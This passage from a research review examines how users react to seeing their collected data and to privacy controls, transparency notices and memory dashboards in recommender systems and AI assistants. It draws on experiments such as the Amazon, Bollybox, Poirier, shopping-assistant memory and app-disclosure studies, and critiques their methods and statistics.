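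Participants had mixed reactions to seeing their data. One was alarmed to find a date of birth and planned to delete it and use temporary chats for some tasks. Another was happy for the company to collect information as long as it improved the answers. A third wanted ChatGPT to remember a coding project but not personal facts, because it should "feel like a machine". Entezami and Endres did not measure concern before participants reviewed their data, so we can't tell from the interviews whether it rose or fell.

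Users probably saved few of these memories deliberately. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had asked for fewer than 5% of them, close to the 4% that Dash and colleagues found in a smaller collection. In January 2026, OpenAI's help page stated that ChatGPT might save details without being asked, and the app displayed a notice when it did. But only 15 of the 20 participants knew that ChatGPT could carry information from one conversation to another, and only 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

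### Why the reactions differ

| Study | What people saw | Where the data came from | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farke and colleagues, 2021 | Their searches, videos and map activity | Google's own services | Concern fell |
| Farke and colleagues, follow-up | The same kinds of record, which they labelled | Google's own services | No overall change |
| Same follow-up, second stage | Advertising interests assigned by Google | Mostly Google's own services | Concern fell |
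| Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues | Companies that had sent data to Facebook | Other companies | Comfort fell |
| Reitinger and colleagues | Charts designed to provoke | Web browsing and Google's advertising profile | Discomfort rose |
| Entezami and Endres | Facts saved by ChatGPT | Their own conversations | Mixed, with no earlier measure |

Inferences do not always worry people more than raw records do. In the table, Google's inferred interests lowered concern, while Facebook's list, which contained no inferences, lowered comfort. Specific inferences may still be more disturbing than broad ones, because people who see charts about their own bedtime or health can less easily assume that everyone has the same label.

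The source of the data fits the results better. People became less worried about data they had given Google while using its services, and more uncomfortable when other companies were involved. Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues suggest this is why their results differ from those of the Google study. The tracker experiment also provides some support, since 57% of participants found the chart of their Google demographics creepy, but 82% found it creepy that data brokers could sell the information. The second question introduced the idea of a sale, so the gap probably overstates how many would have objected unprompted.

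The split may depend more on what surprised people than on whether they were surprised, since a third of the Google users were surprised and concern still fell. Google users mostly learned that a company they knew was tracking them had kept more data than they thought. Facebook users learned that companies they had never connected with Facebook were sending it data about them. The ChatGPT user had supplied the date of birth somewhere but hadn't wanted the assistant to keep it.

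The way a page presents the data clearly matters too, because Reitinger and colleagues varied it at random. They also point out that people often react well to companies' tools and badly to researchers' tools. My Activity emphasises better recommendations and does not mention privacy risks, while the researchers chose their charts for being unsettling. But Facebook's own page also upset people, so a company's design can't always make the facts reassuring.

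No one has varied the source of the data while keeping everything else the same. A simple experiment would show everyone a list of their own visits to shops and tell a random half, truthfully, about the companies that passed the information on. Until someone runs it, data from unexpected third parties best explains the Facebook result, and the design of the charts best explains the difference between the tracker groups.

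### Better informed, or only reassured?

Worrying less can be a sensible response to new information. Someone who feared that Google kept recordings of private conversations but found only recipe searches has good reason to be less concerned. One participant in the follow-up said the interests were much more generic than they had thought and revealed nothing personal. In the 2021 study, 76% said My Activity helped them understand what Google collects.

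But nobody tested what participants had understood. The page showed them records but not what Google infers, and 31 participants suspected that Google was holding back other records. In the follow-up, only about a quarter of participants' labels matched Google's, even with the records in front of them, which suggests that people can't easily work out what Google infers. Some of the mismatch arose because participants invented their own labels, and some because an unusual search may not show up in a profile. Still, these people could hardly have judged the risks of Google's inferences from the records alone.

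People's reasons for being unconcerned also often had little to do with what they had just seen. One said that nothing had ever gone wrong and that the data collection probably helped, which may be true but was equally true before the visit. Given this and the jump in the number of people who mentioned better suggestions, the visit seems to have reassured people more than it taught them.

Greater worry doesn't prove understanding either. The software behind the tracker charts chose the same topic as Google's classifier for about 71% of test pages, so some participants may have been disturbed by interests that no tracker would have assigned to them. On Facebook, 83% of participants felt able to make better privacy decisions after using the page. Its option to clear past activity showed a picture of a bin, but it only disconnected the data from the user's account without deleting it. Arias-Cabarcos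 and colleagues recorded only one complaint that the page offered no real deletion.

To separate the two, researchers would need to measure what people know as well as how they feel, for instance by asking them what the company stores, who supplied it and what a given button does. If concern fell mainly among people whose answers improved, the dashboard would be informing them. Such a study would still miss people who prefer not to look at their data. In the Google follow-up, 19 people dropped out because they chose not to log in.

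## Do controls over data raise trust and reduce privacy concern?

Most of the Facebook users described in the previous section felt able to make better privacy decisions after using a page whose bin icon deleted nothing. A control can evidently change how people feel without doing much to their data. Researchers have used randomised experiments to measure how controls change people's feelings.

Participants with a control over their data usually report slightly less privacy concern than those without one. Trust rises in some experiments and stays the same in others. Most differences are around 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. Almost all the controls were imaginary or part of a mock-up, so these experiments mainly test perceived control.

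### Control over an imagined Amazon history

For their 2014 paper *Privacy Concerns in Online Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Wang and Jin recruited 385 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. All of them had bought something from Amazon in the past year. The researchers asked them to imagine they had also bought 26 other products from Amazon, ranging from furniture and textbooks to HIV tests and a book about making bombs.

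The researchers told a random half of the participants that they could control how far Amazon accessed their demographic information and purchase history in exchange for personalised recommendations. The other half read nothing about control. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how concerned they would be about giving Amazon each of 21 personal details. The researchers then split the participants at random again. One group rated their concern about Amazon using their purchase history for each product (implicit data), and the other rated their concern about Amazon using their product ratings (explicit data).

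| What Amazon would use | Average concern without control | Average concern with control |
|---|---|---|
| Details that don't identify a person, such as age or education | 3.37 | 2.93 |
| Details that do, such as a phone number or home address | 4.18 | About 3.5 |
| Data about ordinary products | 2.23 | 1.91 |
| Data about sensitive products | 3.97 | 3.49 |

The paper repeats 2.93 for identifying details, apparently a copying error. The average across all participants was 3.85, so the group with control must have averaged about 3.5. If so, control lowered concern by about 0.4 standard deviations for identifying details and by 0.2 to 0.3 for everything else. All four differences were statistically significant.

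Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that control reduces concern about purchase history but not about ratings. For ordinary products, concern about purchase history fell from 2.40 without control to 1.91 with it, while concern about ratings stayed at 2.13. They suggest that people who rate a product have already decided to reveal their opinion, so further control adds little. Companies track purchases without asking, and control makes this feel less intrusive.

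A simpler explanation is that the instructions, as the paper describes them, offered control over demographic information and purchase history but did not mention ratings. The people who were asked about ratings therefore had control over other data. Their concern about ordinary products was also near the bottom of the scale, so it could not fall much.

The claim doesn't clearly extend to sensitive products either. For these, the researchers found no significant difference between purchase history and ratings in how much control helped. They write that control can't relieve the high level of concern about sensitive purchases, but in their own figures, concern fell by about half a point with control (p = 0.013). The experiment supports the general finding that people worry less when they believe they have control, but it is weak evidence that designers can leave controls off explicit data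 such as ratings.

### Better value, or more trust?

Zhang and colleagues tested two explanations for the effect. The first was that control makes people trust the company more, but trust in Amazon was practically the same in both groups (p = 0.85). Participants were already Amazon customers, and one sentence about settings may not change an opinion formed over years.

The second explanation comes from the privacy calculus, the theory that people disclose data when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. The researchers asked participants whether, for example, the value they got from Amazon's service was worth the information they gave away. Agreement averaged 4.52 out of 7 with control and 4.24 without, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who saw better value were also less concerned about privacy. In a statistical model, perceived value accounted for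 part of the effect of control on concern about all four kinds of data. When the researchers analysed the two product groups separately, it did so only for purchase history.

However, participants answered the questions about value after rating their concern. Someone who had just reported little concern about 47 items in a row might well conclude that Amazon offers a fair deal. The researchers assigned control at random, so we know it changed both answers, but not whether the sense of value reduced concern or resulted from lower concern.

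### Seeing a setting and using it

The Amazon participants never saw a settings page, so a bare statement was enough to lower their concern. Bo Zhang and S. Shyam Sundar later compared the sight of a privacy setting with its use. For *Proactive vs. reactive personalization* (2019), 299 people tried Bollybox, a mock website that recommended Bollywood films. The researchers randomly gave them one of three versions:

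- One had no sign that users could change their privacy settings.
- One had a list of privacy settings for participants to adjust.
- One only showed that such settings existed.

The researchers also varied whether the site recommended films automatically or asked for the user's consent first. Although the films were the same, participants thought the automatic recommendations were better but worried more about their privacy when they received them.

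According to Penn State's account of the experiment, *Privacy settings can help ease suspicion of recommendation-making sites and apps*, seeing that settings existed gave people a greater sense of control, lowered their concern, and made them more willing to disclose personal information. For participants who had never had their privacy violated, seeing the settings worked as well as adjusting them. Participants who had experienced a violation were harder to reassure, and changing the settings themselves made a difference for them.

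Two participants interviewed about the TikTok mock-up likewise told Wu and colleagues that they would trust a platform more for having options they might never use. But if seeing a setting reassures most people as much as the setting itself, a company can gain people's trust without building a good control. Sundar warned that malicious organisations could exploit this to make people lower their guard. People who had already had a bad experience would be most likely to notice.

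Participants visited Bollybox only once. Users of a real service can find out over time that a setting does less than they assumed, and their reassurance might then wear off or turn into distrust.

### Does transparency help without control?

*Information Transparency and AI Recommender System* (Poirier, Sénécal and Léger, 2025) concluded that telling people how a company uses their data can backfire if they can't do anything about it. *Two Essays on the Consumer’s Decision-Making Assisted by Recommendation Agents* (Poirier, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the Montreal business school HEC, describes the research in detail, covering four online experiments with 1,366 people in total.

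Poirier asked participants to imagine using an app to look for a job, a hotel or a car. They saw a settings screen that listed their preferences for the search, such as salary or working from home, and profile data, such as age, income and browsing history. Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions of this screen. The first showed that the app would use only the stated preferences, and the second that it would also use the profile data. Participants could not change either setting. The third version let them choose. They then rated how willing they were to use the app from 1 to 7, without seeing any recommendations.

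The table gives the average willingness in the first three experiments. The last column combines the results for people who refused to let the app use their profile data and those who allowed it, weighted by group size.

| Experiment | App won't use profile data | App will use profile data | User chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (222 people) | 5.50 | 5.03 | 5.26 (refused 4.97, allowed 5.55) |
| Hotels (341 people) | 5.53 | 5.10 | 5.44 (refused 5.21, allowed 5.89) |
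| Hotels again (382 people) | 5.59 | 5.40 | 5.57 (refused 5.39, allowed 5.87) |

People who had no choice were less willing to use the app if it notified them that it would use their profile data. Willingness fell in all three experiments, but the drop was statistically significant only in the first (p = 0.038). It just missed significance in the second (p = 0.071) and was small in the third (p = 0.385). Combining the results with Stouffer's method, a standard way to pool p-values, gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the drop is probably real, though it may be smaller than the first experiment suggests.

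Among participants who could choose whether the app used their profile data, those who allowed it trusted the app more and were more willing to adopt it than those who refused. Poirier takes this to mean that when users have control, an app gains from telling them that it uses their data. But participants chose which group they were in, and people who already like and trust an app are more likely to let it use their data, so the same gap could appear even if the control had no effect. Poirier found no sign that the groups differed in age, gender or education, but these don't measure how much participants trusted the app before they chose.

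Poirier assigned the choice at random, so a fairer test groups together everyone who had a choice, whatever they chose. They were between 0.17 and 0.34 points more willing to adopt the app than people whose profile data it would use regardless. They were no more willing than people whose profile data it would not use, and in the jobs experiment they were 0.24 points less willing. These averages are approximate because Poirier adjusted the published figures for age, education and other traits. They suggest that offering a choice makes up for most of the drop in willingness caused by announcing that the app will use profile data, and that not using the data works at least as well.

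However, all three screens disclosed the app's data use, so the experiments compare using profile data with not using it. People may have objected to the use itself. If an app had used their data secretly, they would not have objected, but only because they didn't know about it.

To isolate transparency, researchers need a version without any disclosure. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, designed an experiment that includes one. It uses five versions of a mock news site:

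- The first shows a list of recommended headlines with no explanation.
- The second adds a cookie notice that says what data the site collects.
- The third lets readers accept or decline that collection.
- The fourth has the notice without the choice, but lets readers set what share of their headlines the AI recommends, down to zero.
- The fifth has both controls.

Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of transparency alone, and comparing the second with the third would show what a choice about data adds. The fourth version tests control over the result, which many people in the earlier interviews seemed to want more than control over data. Everyone sees the same 12 headlines at the end, so the quality of the recommendations can't explain any difference. The researchers chose headlines that had interested Democrats and Republicans about equally in a pre-test with 55 people.

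The work-in-progress version of the paper describes this design, with 500 participants planned, but reports no results. One weakness of the design is that readers who decline data collection see a note that their headlines are random, so they may rate the site lower because they think they got a worse service. Real users who refuse to share data often do get a worse service, but the note makes it harder to tell whether people are judging the control itself or the worse service that comes with declining.

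Adding a control doesn't guarantee a good reaction. Facebook's list of companies made people less comfortable, even though they could disconnect the data on the same page.

### An editable memory for a shopping assistant

AI memory is a hard case for transparency because an assistant can bring up stored facts mid-conversation. *Remembering or monitoring?* (Huang, Huang and Guo, 2026) reports six experiments on how people react to this, with 2,140 participants. The researchers recruited students and local residents through a business college in China between March and June 2026.

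In most of the experiments, participants asked a shopping assistant, which ran on a Google language model, to recommend a jacket. The assistant always offered the same three options. The researchers randomly varied only what it claimed to remember:

- In the **relevant** condition, it mentioned something that suited the task, such as the person's budget or a preference for comfort.
- In the **intrusive** condition, it mentioned something sensitive or unrelated, such as late-night browsing or signs of stress.
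- In the **no-memory** condition, it gave the recommendation alone.

The memories were all made up. Participants had never used the assistant before, and the researchers told them afterwards that the details were fictitious.

| Experiment | Outcome, from 1 to 7 | Relevant | No memory | Intrusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (264 people) | Trust | 4.86 | 4.47 | 4.35 |
| Study 2 (289 people) | Trust | 4.49 | 4.17 | 3.59 |
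| Study 3 (410 people), jackets | Trust | About 5.1 | About 4.6 | 4.15 |
| Study 3, sleep products | Trust | About 5.2 | About 4.4 | 3.48 |
| Study 4 (516 people) | Trust | About 4.8 | About 4.4 | About 4.0 |
| Study 5 (318 people) | Willingness to share more data | 4.86 | 4.20 | About 3.9 |

The approximate figures are derived from the differences the paper reports. In Study 6, with 343 people, those who heard a relevant memory were 0.75 points more willing to opt in than those who heard an intrusive one.

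Participants consistently preferred relevant memories to intrusive ones. Compared with no memory, relevant memories clearly raised trust only in Study 1, and intrusive memories clearly lowered it only in Study 2. Memories made no significant difference to people's interest in buying, so a shop that tracked only sales might not notice that its assistant was putting people off.

In Study 4, half of the participants also had a dashboard for inspecting, editing and deleting the assistant's memories. Average trust was 4.49 with the dashboard (SD = 0.91) and 4.30 without it (SD = 1.00). This gain of 0.19 points, about 0.2 standard deviations, was statistically significant (p = 0.019). The gap in trust between relevant and intrusive memories was more than four times as large, at 0.83 points.

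When the assistant had mentioned an intrusive memory, the dashboard raised trust only from 3.89 to 4.03, a gain of 0.14 points that is slightly below the average. Huang and colleagues had expected the dashboard to help most in this condition, because people could delete the detail that bothered them. Instead, intrusive memories lowered trust about as much with the dashboard as without it. Even with the dashboard, people trusted an assistant that had made an intrusive remark less than one that had mentioned no memory.

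The experiment doesn't rule out that a dashboard can repair this damage. Compared with no memory, an intrusive memory lowered trust by 0.47 points on average. The 95% interval for the dashboard's effect on this loss runs from −0.22 to 0.54 points, so a moderate effect is possible. The study had too few participants to detect this effect unless it was about nine times as large as the one it found.

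The made-up memories are a more serious limitation. If an assistant wrongly tells a man that he has been stressed lately, he can delete the claim, but he may reasonably wonder where it came from and whether the assistant will invent another. Huang and colleagues did not ask whether participants believed the memories. They also did not check whether the dashboard made people feel in control, so it may have failed to do that, or feeling in control may not have helped. They limit their conclusion to this one dashboard, as participants saw it in a single session.

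The intrusive memories were also more sensitive than the relevant ones and less useful for choosing a jacket, and they implied that the assistant had been watching. Huang and colleagues favour an explanation from contextual integrity, the theory that a data flow is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which the data was given, but their experiments can't separate it from the other possible explanations.

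A dashboard might not help much here because the assistant has already made the remark by the time the user opens it. Deleting the memory stops the assistant from repeating the remark but can't undo the impression it left. Participants who had the dashboard rated the remembered details as slightly less appropriate (4.14 compared with 4.30), but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.053). Users' trust in an assistant may depend more on which memories it mentions than on the tools for managing them.

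### The control paradox

Reduced concern is good for users if they are also safer. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein argued in *Misplaced Confidences* (2013) that people who feel in control may disclose so much more that they end up at greater risk. They call this the control paradox and compare it to evidence that drivers who wear seat belts drive more recklessly, so that belts save fewer lives than engineers would expect.

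The argument depends on three stages in the life of a piece of data. A person releases it, others get access to it, and then someone uses it. Privacy settings mostly govern the first stage and part of the second. A Facebook user can decide which friends see a photo, but not what those friends do with it. The harm usually comes at the last stage, so a sensible user would consider what is likely to happen to the photo after it is posted.

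Brandimarte and colleagues give three reasons why people might not ask about risks that a privacy setting doesn't cover. People often don't think through the consequences of a choice before making it. Their attention is limited, so a prominent setting can distract them from those risks. They also tend to overestimate the importance of their own actions compared with other people's.

In the first experiment, 132 students at a North American university took a 40-question survey about their lives and could skip any question. The researchers said the answers would go into profiles on a new campus networking site. They told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group faced less risk, because each answer had only a 50% chance of appearing online, but the researchers intended the random draw to make them feel less in control.

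Students who expected their profile to be published for certain answered 80.8% of the most intrusive questions, compared with 61.5% among students whose profile might never appear (p < 0.001). The gap was smaller for harmless questions. One alternative explanation is that the second group made less effort, but the researchers counted the words in answers to open questions about courses and found no significant difference between the groups.

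The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied who could see the site. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if teaching staff as well as other students could see the site. Staff access made less difference when publication was certain. Students reported more privacy concern about uncertain publication to other students than about certain publication to students and staff. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that feeling in control of release distracts people from who will see the data. The paper's statistics for the smaller effect are inconsistent, since a t-value of 0.864 can't give the printed p-value of 0.052, but the test of the overall pattern was significant (p < 0.05).

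A third experiment gave participants more control instead of less. The researchers report that, across all three experiments, people disclosed more when they felt more in control, even when the objective risk was higher.

The first two experiments have an important weakness as evidence about privacy settings. They varied whether a student's profile was certain to be published, not how much control students had in the ordinary sense, since all of them could decide which questions to answer. Students in the second experiment did report feeling less in control when publication was uncertain, as the researchers intended. But a lottery over which profiles go online could also make a site seem odd or badly run, and people might disclose less for that reason.

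*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an online field experiment on the privacy paradox, the apparent inconsistency between people's concern about privacy and what they disclose. Cofone attributes this inconsistency to uncertainty about risk and argues that "paradox" is the wrong word for it. The work suggests that people who seem to misjudge a risk may have no good way to estimate it, though the experiment was not a replication of the control paradox.

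The Bollybox experiment is closer to everyday recommenders and partly supports the paradox. People who merely saw that privacy settings existed became more willing to disclose data, although the site's handling of data had not changed. However, the site was invented and participants only said what they would be willing to disclose, whereas the campus students typed in real answers that they expected others to read.

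Control doesn't always lead people to disclose data, and they may use it to protect themselves. In Poirier's first three experiments, participants imagined searching for a job or a hotel. Of the 530 who could decide whether the app used their profile data, 326 (62%) refused. Poirier had no comparable group with a weaker form of choice, so the figure can't show whether control made people more or less open. The results may differ from those of the campus experiments because Poirier's screen asked people directly about a use of their data, while the campus experiments drew more attention to publication than to later uses.

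Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte (2013) suggested in their essay *Gone in 15 Seconds* that people might not make better decisions even if controls and notices were simpler. Having control might reassure people enough that they make riskier disclosures, and companies could easily weaken the effect of transparency by framing a notice differently or distracting people from it.

Disclosing more is sometimes reasonable, though. If a setting really prevents a company from using people's location for advertising, they have good reason to share it more freely with a map app. The paradox becomes harmful when people think a control covers more than it does. For example, a user might turn off Google's personalised recommendations, feel safer and search more openly. She would then give Google more data than before, because the company keeps collecting it.

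## How do purpose and comfort decide what people share?

Feeling in control may lead people to share more, but they still choose what to share and with whom. A user might let a map app track her location for directions but object if the company uses the same data to sell advertising. Researchers mostly explain such choices with two theories, the privacy calculus and contextual integrity. Experiments support parts of both, but people's stated comfort with a recipient doesn't always match what they disclose.

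### Two theories of selective sharing

According to the privacy calculus, users respond to each request for data by weighing benefits, such as better suggestions, against risks, such as unwanted advertising or a leak. They have to guess at both, because they seldom know how much the data will improve the suggestions or what else the company will do with it.

Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, starts from people's expectations about where information may go. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) use the theory to describe a data flow by five elements: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the conditions under which it passes, called the transmission principle. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the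 doctor breaks that confidence and sends the information to the wrong recipient. This violates the patient's privacy even if no harm follows.

Suppose a phone records that its owner was on a certain street at 7 p.m. The two theories would apply to three uses of that record as follows.

| Use of the location record | Privacy calculus | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | She shares it, because she can't get directions otherwise | Acceptable, because she gave her location to find her way |
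| Restaurant tips | She shares it if she wants tips enough to accept the risk | Acceptable if people expect map apps to suggest places nearby, but less so if the app draws on months of old trips |
| Advertising | She refuses unless she gets enough in return | Unacceptable if she gave her location only to find her way |

The predictions of the privacy calculus and contextual integrity differ most clearly when a company offers payment. If it offers users a $5 voucher for letting advertisers use their location, the privacy calculus predicts that some people who had refused will now accept. Under contextual integrity, the voucher doesn't make the advertiser an appropriate recipient. A defender of contextual integrity could reply that a paid agreement creates a new setting with its own norms, but this reply makes the theory hard to test.

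The privacy calculus and contextual integrity also differ over harmless requests for data that bring the user no benefit. A resident who knows every restaurant nearby gains nothing from restaurant recommendations, so the privacy calculus predicts that she will refuse. Contextual integrity predicts only that she won't find the request improper, because it concerns which data flows are acceptable and does little to predict which ones people will bother to allow. Comfort ratings therefore test contextual integrity more directly than disclosure records do.

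*Making Decisions about Privacy* (Knijnenburg and Kobsa, 2013) reviews earlier experiments with payment, which had mixed results. In 2007, Hui and colleagues found that people were more willing to fill out a marketing survey as the reward rose from $0.60 to $5.40, as the privacy calculus predicts. In 2010, Li and colleagues studied an online fax service and found that rewards made people less willing to share information that seemed irrelevant to the service, and made no difference when the information seemed relevant. This fits contextual integrity better than the privacy calculus, but the calculus could also explain it if people took payment for an irrelevant detail as a sign of hidden risk.

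### What people gave an app recommender

Knijnenburg and Kobsa ran an experiment between June 2011 and February 2012. Participants tested a mock-up of a phone app recommender and believed that a company named Appy would receive their data. The abstract lists 493 participants, but the analysis includes 491.

The mock-up made 31 requests. For 19 demographic details, such as age and household income, participants typed in an answer or declined. For 12 kinds of context data, such as location and emails, they only said whether they would allow access. They knew they would get no recommendations.

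Kobsa and Knijnenburg (2014), in *Let's Do It at My Place Instead?*, repeated the 12 context requests in a more realistic setting. They analysed data from 390 people in the United States who installed an Android app called Check-it-Out on their own phones. The app supposedly recommended things such as concerts, shop offers and people with similar interests, and it also asked 12 demographic questions.

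| Data requested | Disclosed or allowed in the mock-up (2013) | Disclosed or allowed in the phone app (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship status | 88.6% | 93.6% |
| Household income | 74.2% | 80.8% |
| Household savings | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| Phone model | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| Location | 84.8% | 50.5% |
| Calendar | 62.9% | 49.7% |
| Web browsing | 48.3% | 56.9% |
| Microphone | 50.9% | 17.9% |
| Emails | 36.7% | 16.4% |
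| Credit card purchases | 20.1% | 0.0% |

Across all 12 kinds of context data, the average permission rate fell from 64% in the mock-up to 51% in the phone app. For the 11 demographic questions that appeared in both studies, the average rose slightly, from 82% to 85%, so the phone users were not more guarded in general.

The most likely reason for the drop is that an app on someone's own phone could start tracking them, whereas the mock-up ran in a browser and could only record a "yes". For context data, the mock-up therefore measured something closer to intention. Tiredness can't explain the fall for location, because the app asked for it fourth out of 24 requests. The apps also had different purposes, and people may see less reason to share their location for shop offers than for app suggestions. The zero for credit cards may be a recording error, since about one person in six allowed access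 to emails.

### Why did explaining the benefits backfire?

The 2013 experiment mainly tested whether a short message beside each request would help people decide. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no message or one of four types, three of which included a random percentage between 5 and 95. *Privacy in Mobile Personalized Systems*, a 2012 workshop paper by Knijnenburg, Kobsa and Saldamli, reports how much each message changed people's opinions, in standard deviations.

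| What the message told users | Help with deciding | Trust in the company | Satisfaction with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much better their own recommendations would be | +0.90 | No clear change | −0.40 |
| How many other users had disclosed this | No clear change | No clear change | −0.44 |
| How many other users got better recommendations by disclosing it | +0.77 | −0.41 | −0.66 |
| What the app could recommend with the data | +0.50 | −0.26 (p = 0.071) | −0.29 (p = 0.064) |

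People found three of the four messages helpful, but all four tended to make them less satisfied. The evidence that the messages lowered trust is weaker, because only the one about other users' better recommendations clearly did so and the messages' overall effect on trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

None of the messages raised disclosure. When the mock-up asked for context data first, people who saw no message allowed 75.8% of the requests, while those who saw a percentage allowed between 62% and 66%. The message that simply gave the purpose of a request did the least harm, as it didn't significantly lower disclosure in any of the comparisons.

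*Contextualized Communication of Privacy Practices and Personalization Benefits* (Kobsa and Teltzrow, 2004), an earlier experiment, found the opposite. It compared two versions of an online bookshop that claimed to personalise its recommendations. One only linked to its privacy statement, while the other also explained, beside the questions, what the shop did with the data and how customers would benefit. Knijnenburg and Kobsa report that people were about 8.3% more likely to disclose information when they knew the benefits, and that they also bought considerably more books.

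The random percentages are one possible reason for the difference. A person who reads that a detail will improve her recommendations by 8% sees little benefit in sharing it, so refusing is sensible under the privacy calculus. In separate interviews with 17 people who tried a paper prototype, 11 gave a low percentage as a reason to refuse, while only five gave a high one as a reason to disclose. Nine doubted that the figures were true.

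But this can't be the whole explanation, because even high percentages didn't increase disclosure. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that any justification also works as a warning, because a company that gives reasons for wanting someone's calendar reminds them that sharing it might be risky. They cite an experiment by John, Acquisti and Loewenstein in which a professional-looking website raised more privacy concern than an amateurish one, perhaps because the professional look reminded people of privacy.

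The bookshop might have avoided this problem by explaining its privacy practices along with the benefits. The app's messages gave people a reason to think about privacy but no information about how Appy would protect their data. The bookshop also let participants buy a real book, whereas the app was a mock-up that offered nothing in return. Either difference could explain the result. Because the bookshop explained its privacy practices and the benefits together, its 8% gain isn't clear evidence that explaining benefits works by itself.

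The interviews partly support the privacy calculus. Of the 17 people, 16 mentioned usefulness as a reason to disclose something, and nine decided at some point that a useful disclosure was "not worth the risk". However, 14 refused to disclose some things they considered too private, even when the message gave a high percentage. For those items, the promised benefit was either too small or irrelevant.

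### The order of requests

Disclosure also depended partly on the order of the requests, as well as on the data and its purpose. People disclosed more of whatever the mock-up asked for first. They gave 93.1% of the demographic details when these came first and 79.2% when they came after the context data. They gave 67.0% of the context data when it came first and 60.4% when it came second.

Knijnenburg and Kobsa consider two explanations. People may become warier as a company learns more about them, because details that seem harmless alone can reveal a lot together. Five interviewees mentioned this. Or they may get tired. Nine interviewees complained of too many requests.

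The researchers favour wariness over tiredness as the explanation. They argue that tiredness should affect demographic questions more, because people have to type the answers, whereas in their statistical model the order had a larger effect on context data. But the percentages fell by 14 points for demographic details and seven for context data, so tiredness remains plausible. The model's result may differ because it used only seven items of each type.

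A company could take advantage of the effect by asking for the most sensitive data first. Knijnenburg and Kobsa suggest giving these requests priority, but say it is unclear how far designers can go without offending users.

### Does it matter who receives the data?

The 2014 phone experiment also tested whether people share more when their data stays on their own device. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the app would process their data on the phone, or that it would send everything to Amazon, to a fictitious company called American Personalization, or to "the Cloud". Participants scored an average of 13.4 out of 15 on a test of whether they understood what they had been told.

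People whose data stayed on the phone were less concerned about the app than those whose data went to Amazon or the Cloud, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The overall difference between the four groups was not significant, however (p = 0.107). Disclosure hardly varied at all:

| Where the data went | Requests granted |
|---|---|
| Stayed on the phone | 68.7% |
| American Personalization | 66.6% |
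| Amazon | 67.8% |
| The Cloud | 68.7% |

One reason may be that people didn't think of their phones as especially safe. They rated Amazon higher for protecting their data, and in a pilot test, some people worried that a thief could get at data on a phone. Those in the phone group said they would feel better protected if they could lock a lost phone remotely. Kobsa and Knijnenburg's model predicts that remote locking would raise disclosure slightly, but they didn't test this.

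Another possible reason is that each participant encountered only one recipient and had nothing to compare it with. The recipient did make a difference in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which asked people to rate several. Over three days, 80 people aged 65 to 80 talked to an assistant about their health, habits and memories. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they would be with different uses of seven types of data, always for personalised support.

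Average comfort was 5.50 for use by the assistant itself, 5.28 for sharing with clinicians and 5.05 for sharing with care partners, such as relatives or home aides. The type of data accounted for about four times as much of the variation in comfort as the recipient did. Average comfort was 5.89 for demographic information, 4.90 for voice recordings and 4.59 for personal memories from the conversations. The effect of the recipient also depended on the type of data, as contextual integrity predicts.

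The results don't show that older people trust software more than doctors. Participants rated sharing with people on the second day and use by the assistant on the third, so they had more experience with the assistant when they judged it. They had also already given the assistant their data, while sending it on to a doctor would be a further step, and no doctor or relative actually received any. The researchers had told participants that only the research team could access their data, so they may not have thought about the company that would run such a service.

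If comfort depends on both the recipient and the type of data, a settings page has to combine the two. *An experiment on data sharing options designs for eHealth interventions* (Bartali and van Velsen, 2023) compared two ways of doing this for an online grief programme. One page listed types of data and let users choose who could receive each. The other listed recipients, such as a psychologist or researchers, and let users choose what each could see. The researchers showed each of 123 people a screenshot of one version and asked them to imagine being a 72-year-old widow.

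People felt more in control with the page arranged by data type, which scored 3.57 out of 5, compared with 3.22 for the other layout (p = 0.03). Trust, privacy concern and ease of use did not differ significantly. The result for control is weak, because a standard correction for four comparisons would raise its p-value to about 0.12. Participants also made no choices about their own data. Some commented that the page didn't explain how each recipient would use the data, so neither layout gave them enough information about purpose.

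### Telling an assistant only what it needs

The disability interviews show how people limit data to one purpose when no setting does it for them. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or had cut back on using them. Asked what they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction they had given it rather than a diagnosis. One had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair, to get ideas for accessible outings, but had never named the condition. The newcomer in Grenoble who planned to remove History when it wasn't useful took a similar approach.

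People named a diagnosis mainly when they had a medical question or when they expected the name to save them a long explanation. Naming it didn't always help. One person had told an assistant about a muscle disease, and the assistant still suggested getting up and taking a walk.

How much people told assistants, compared with other people, depended on whether they thought of the assistant or the company behind it as the recipient. Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant, because it needed the information to help and wouldn't judge them. Three thought more about the company and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. The same person can therefore find a message appropriate or inappropriate, depending on which recipient comes to mind.

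Taheri and colleagues cite a larger 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which also found that preferences depended on who received the images. For reading sensitive documents, 60% of respondents would prefer an AI tool to a human if the tool neither saved nor shared the images, but 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the tool if a technology company received the images.

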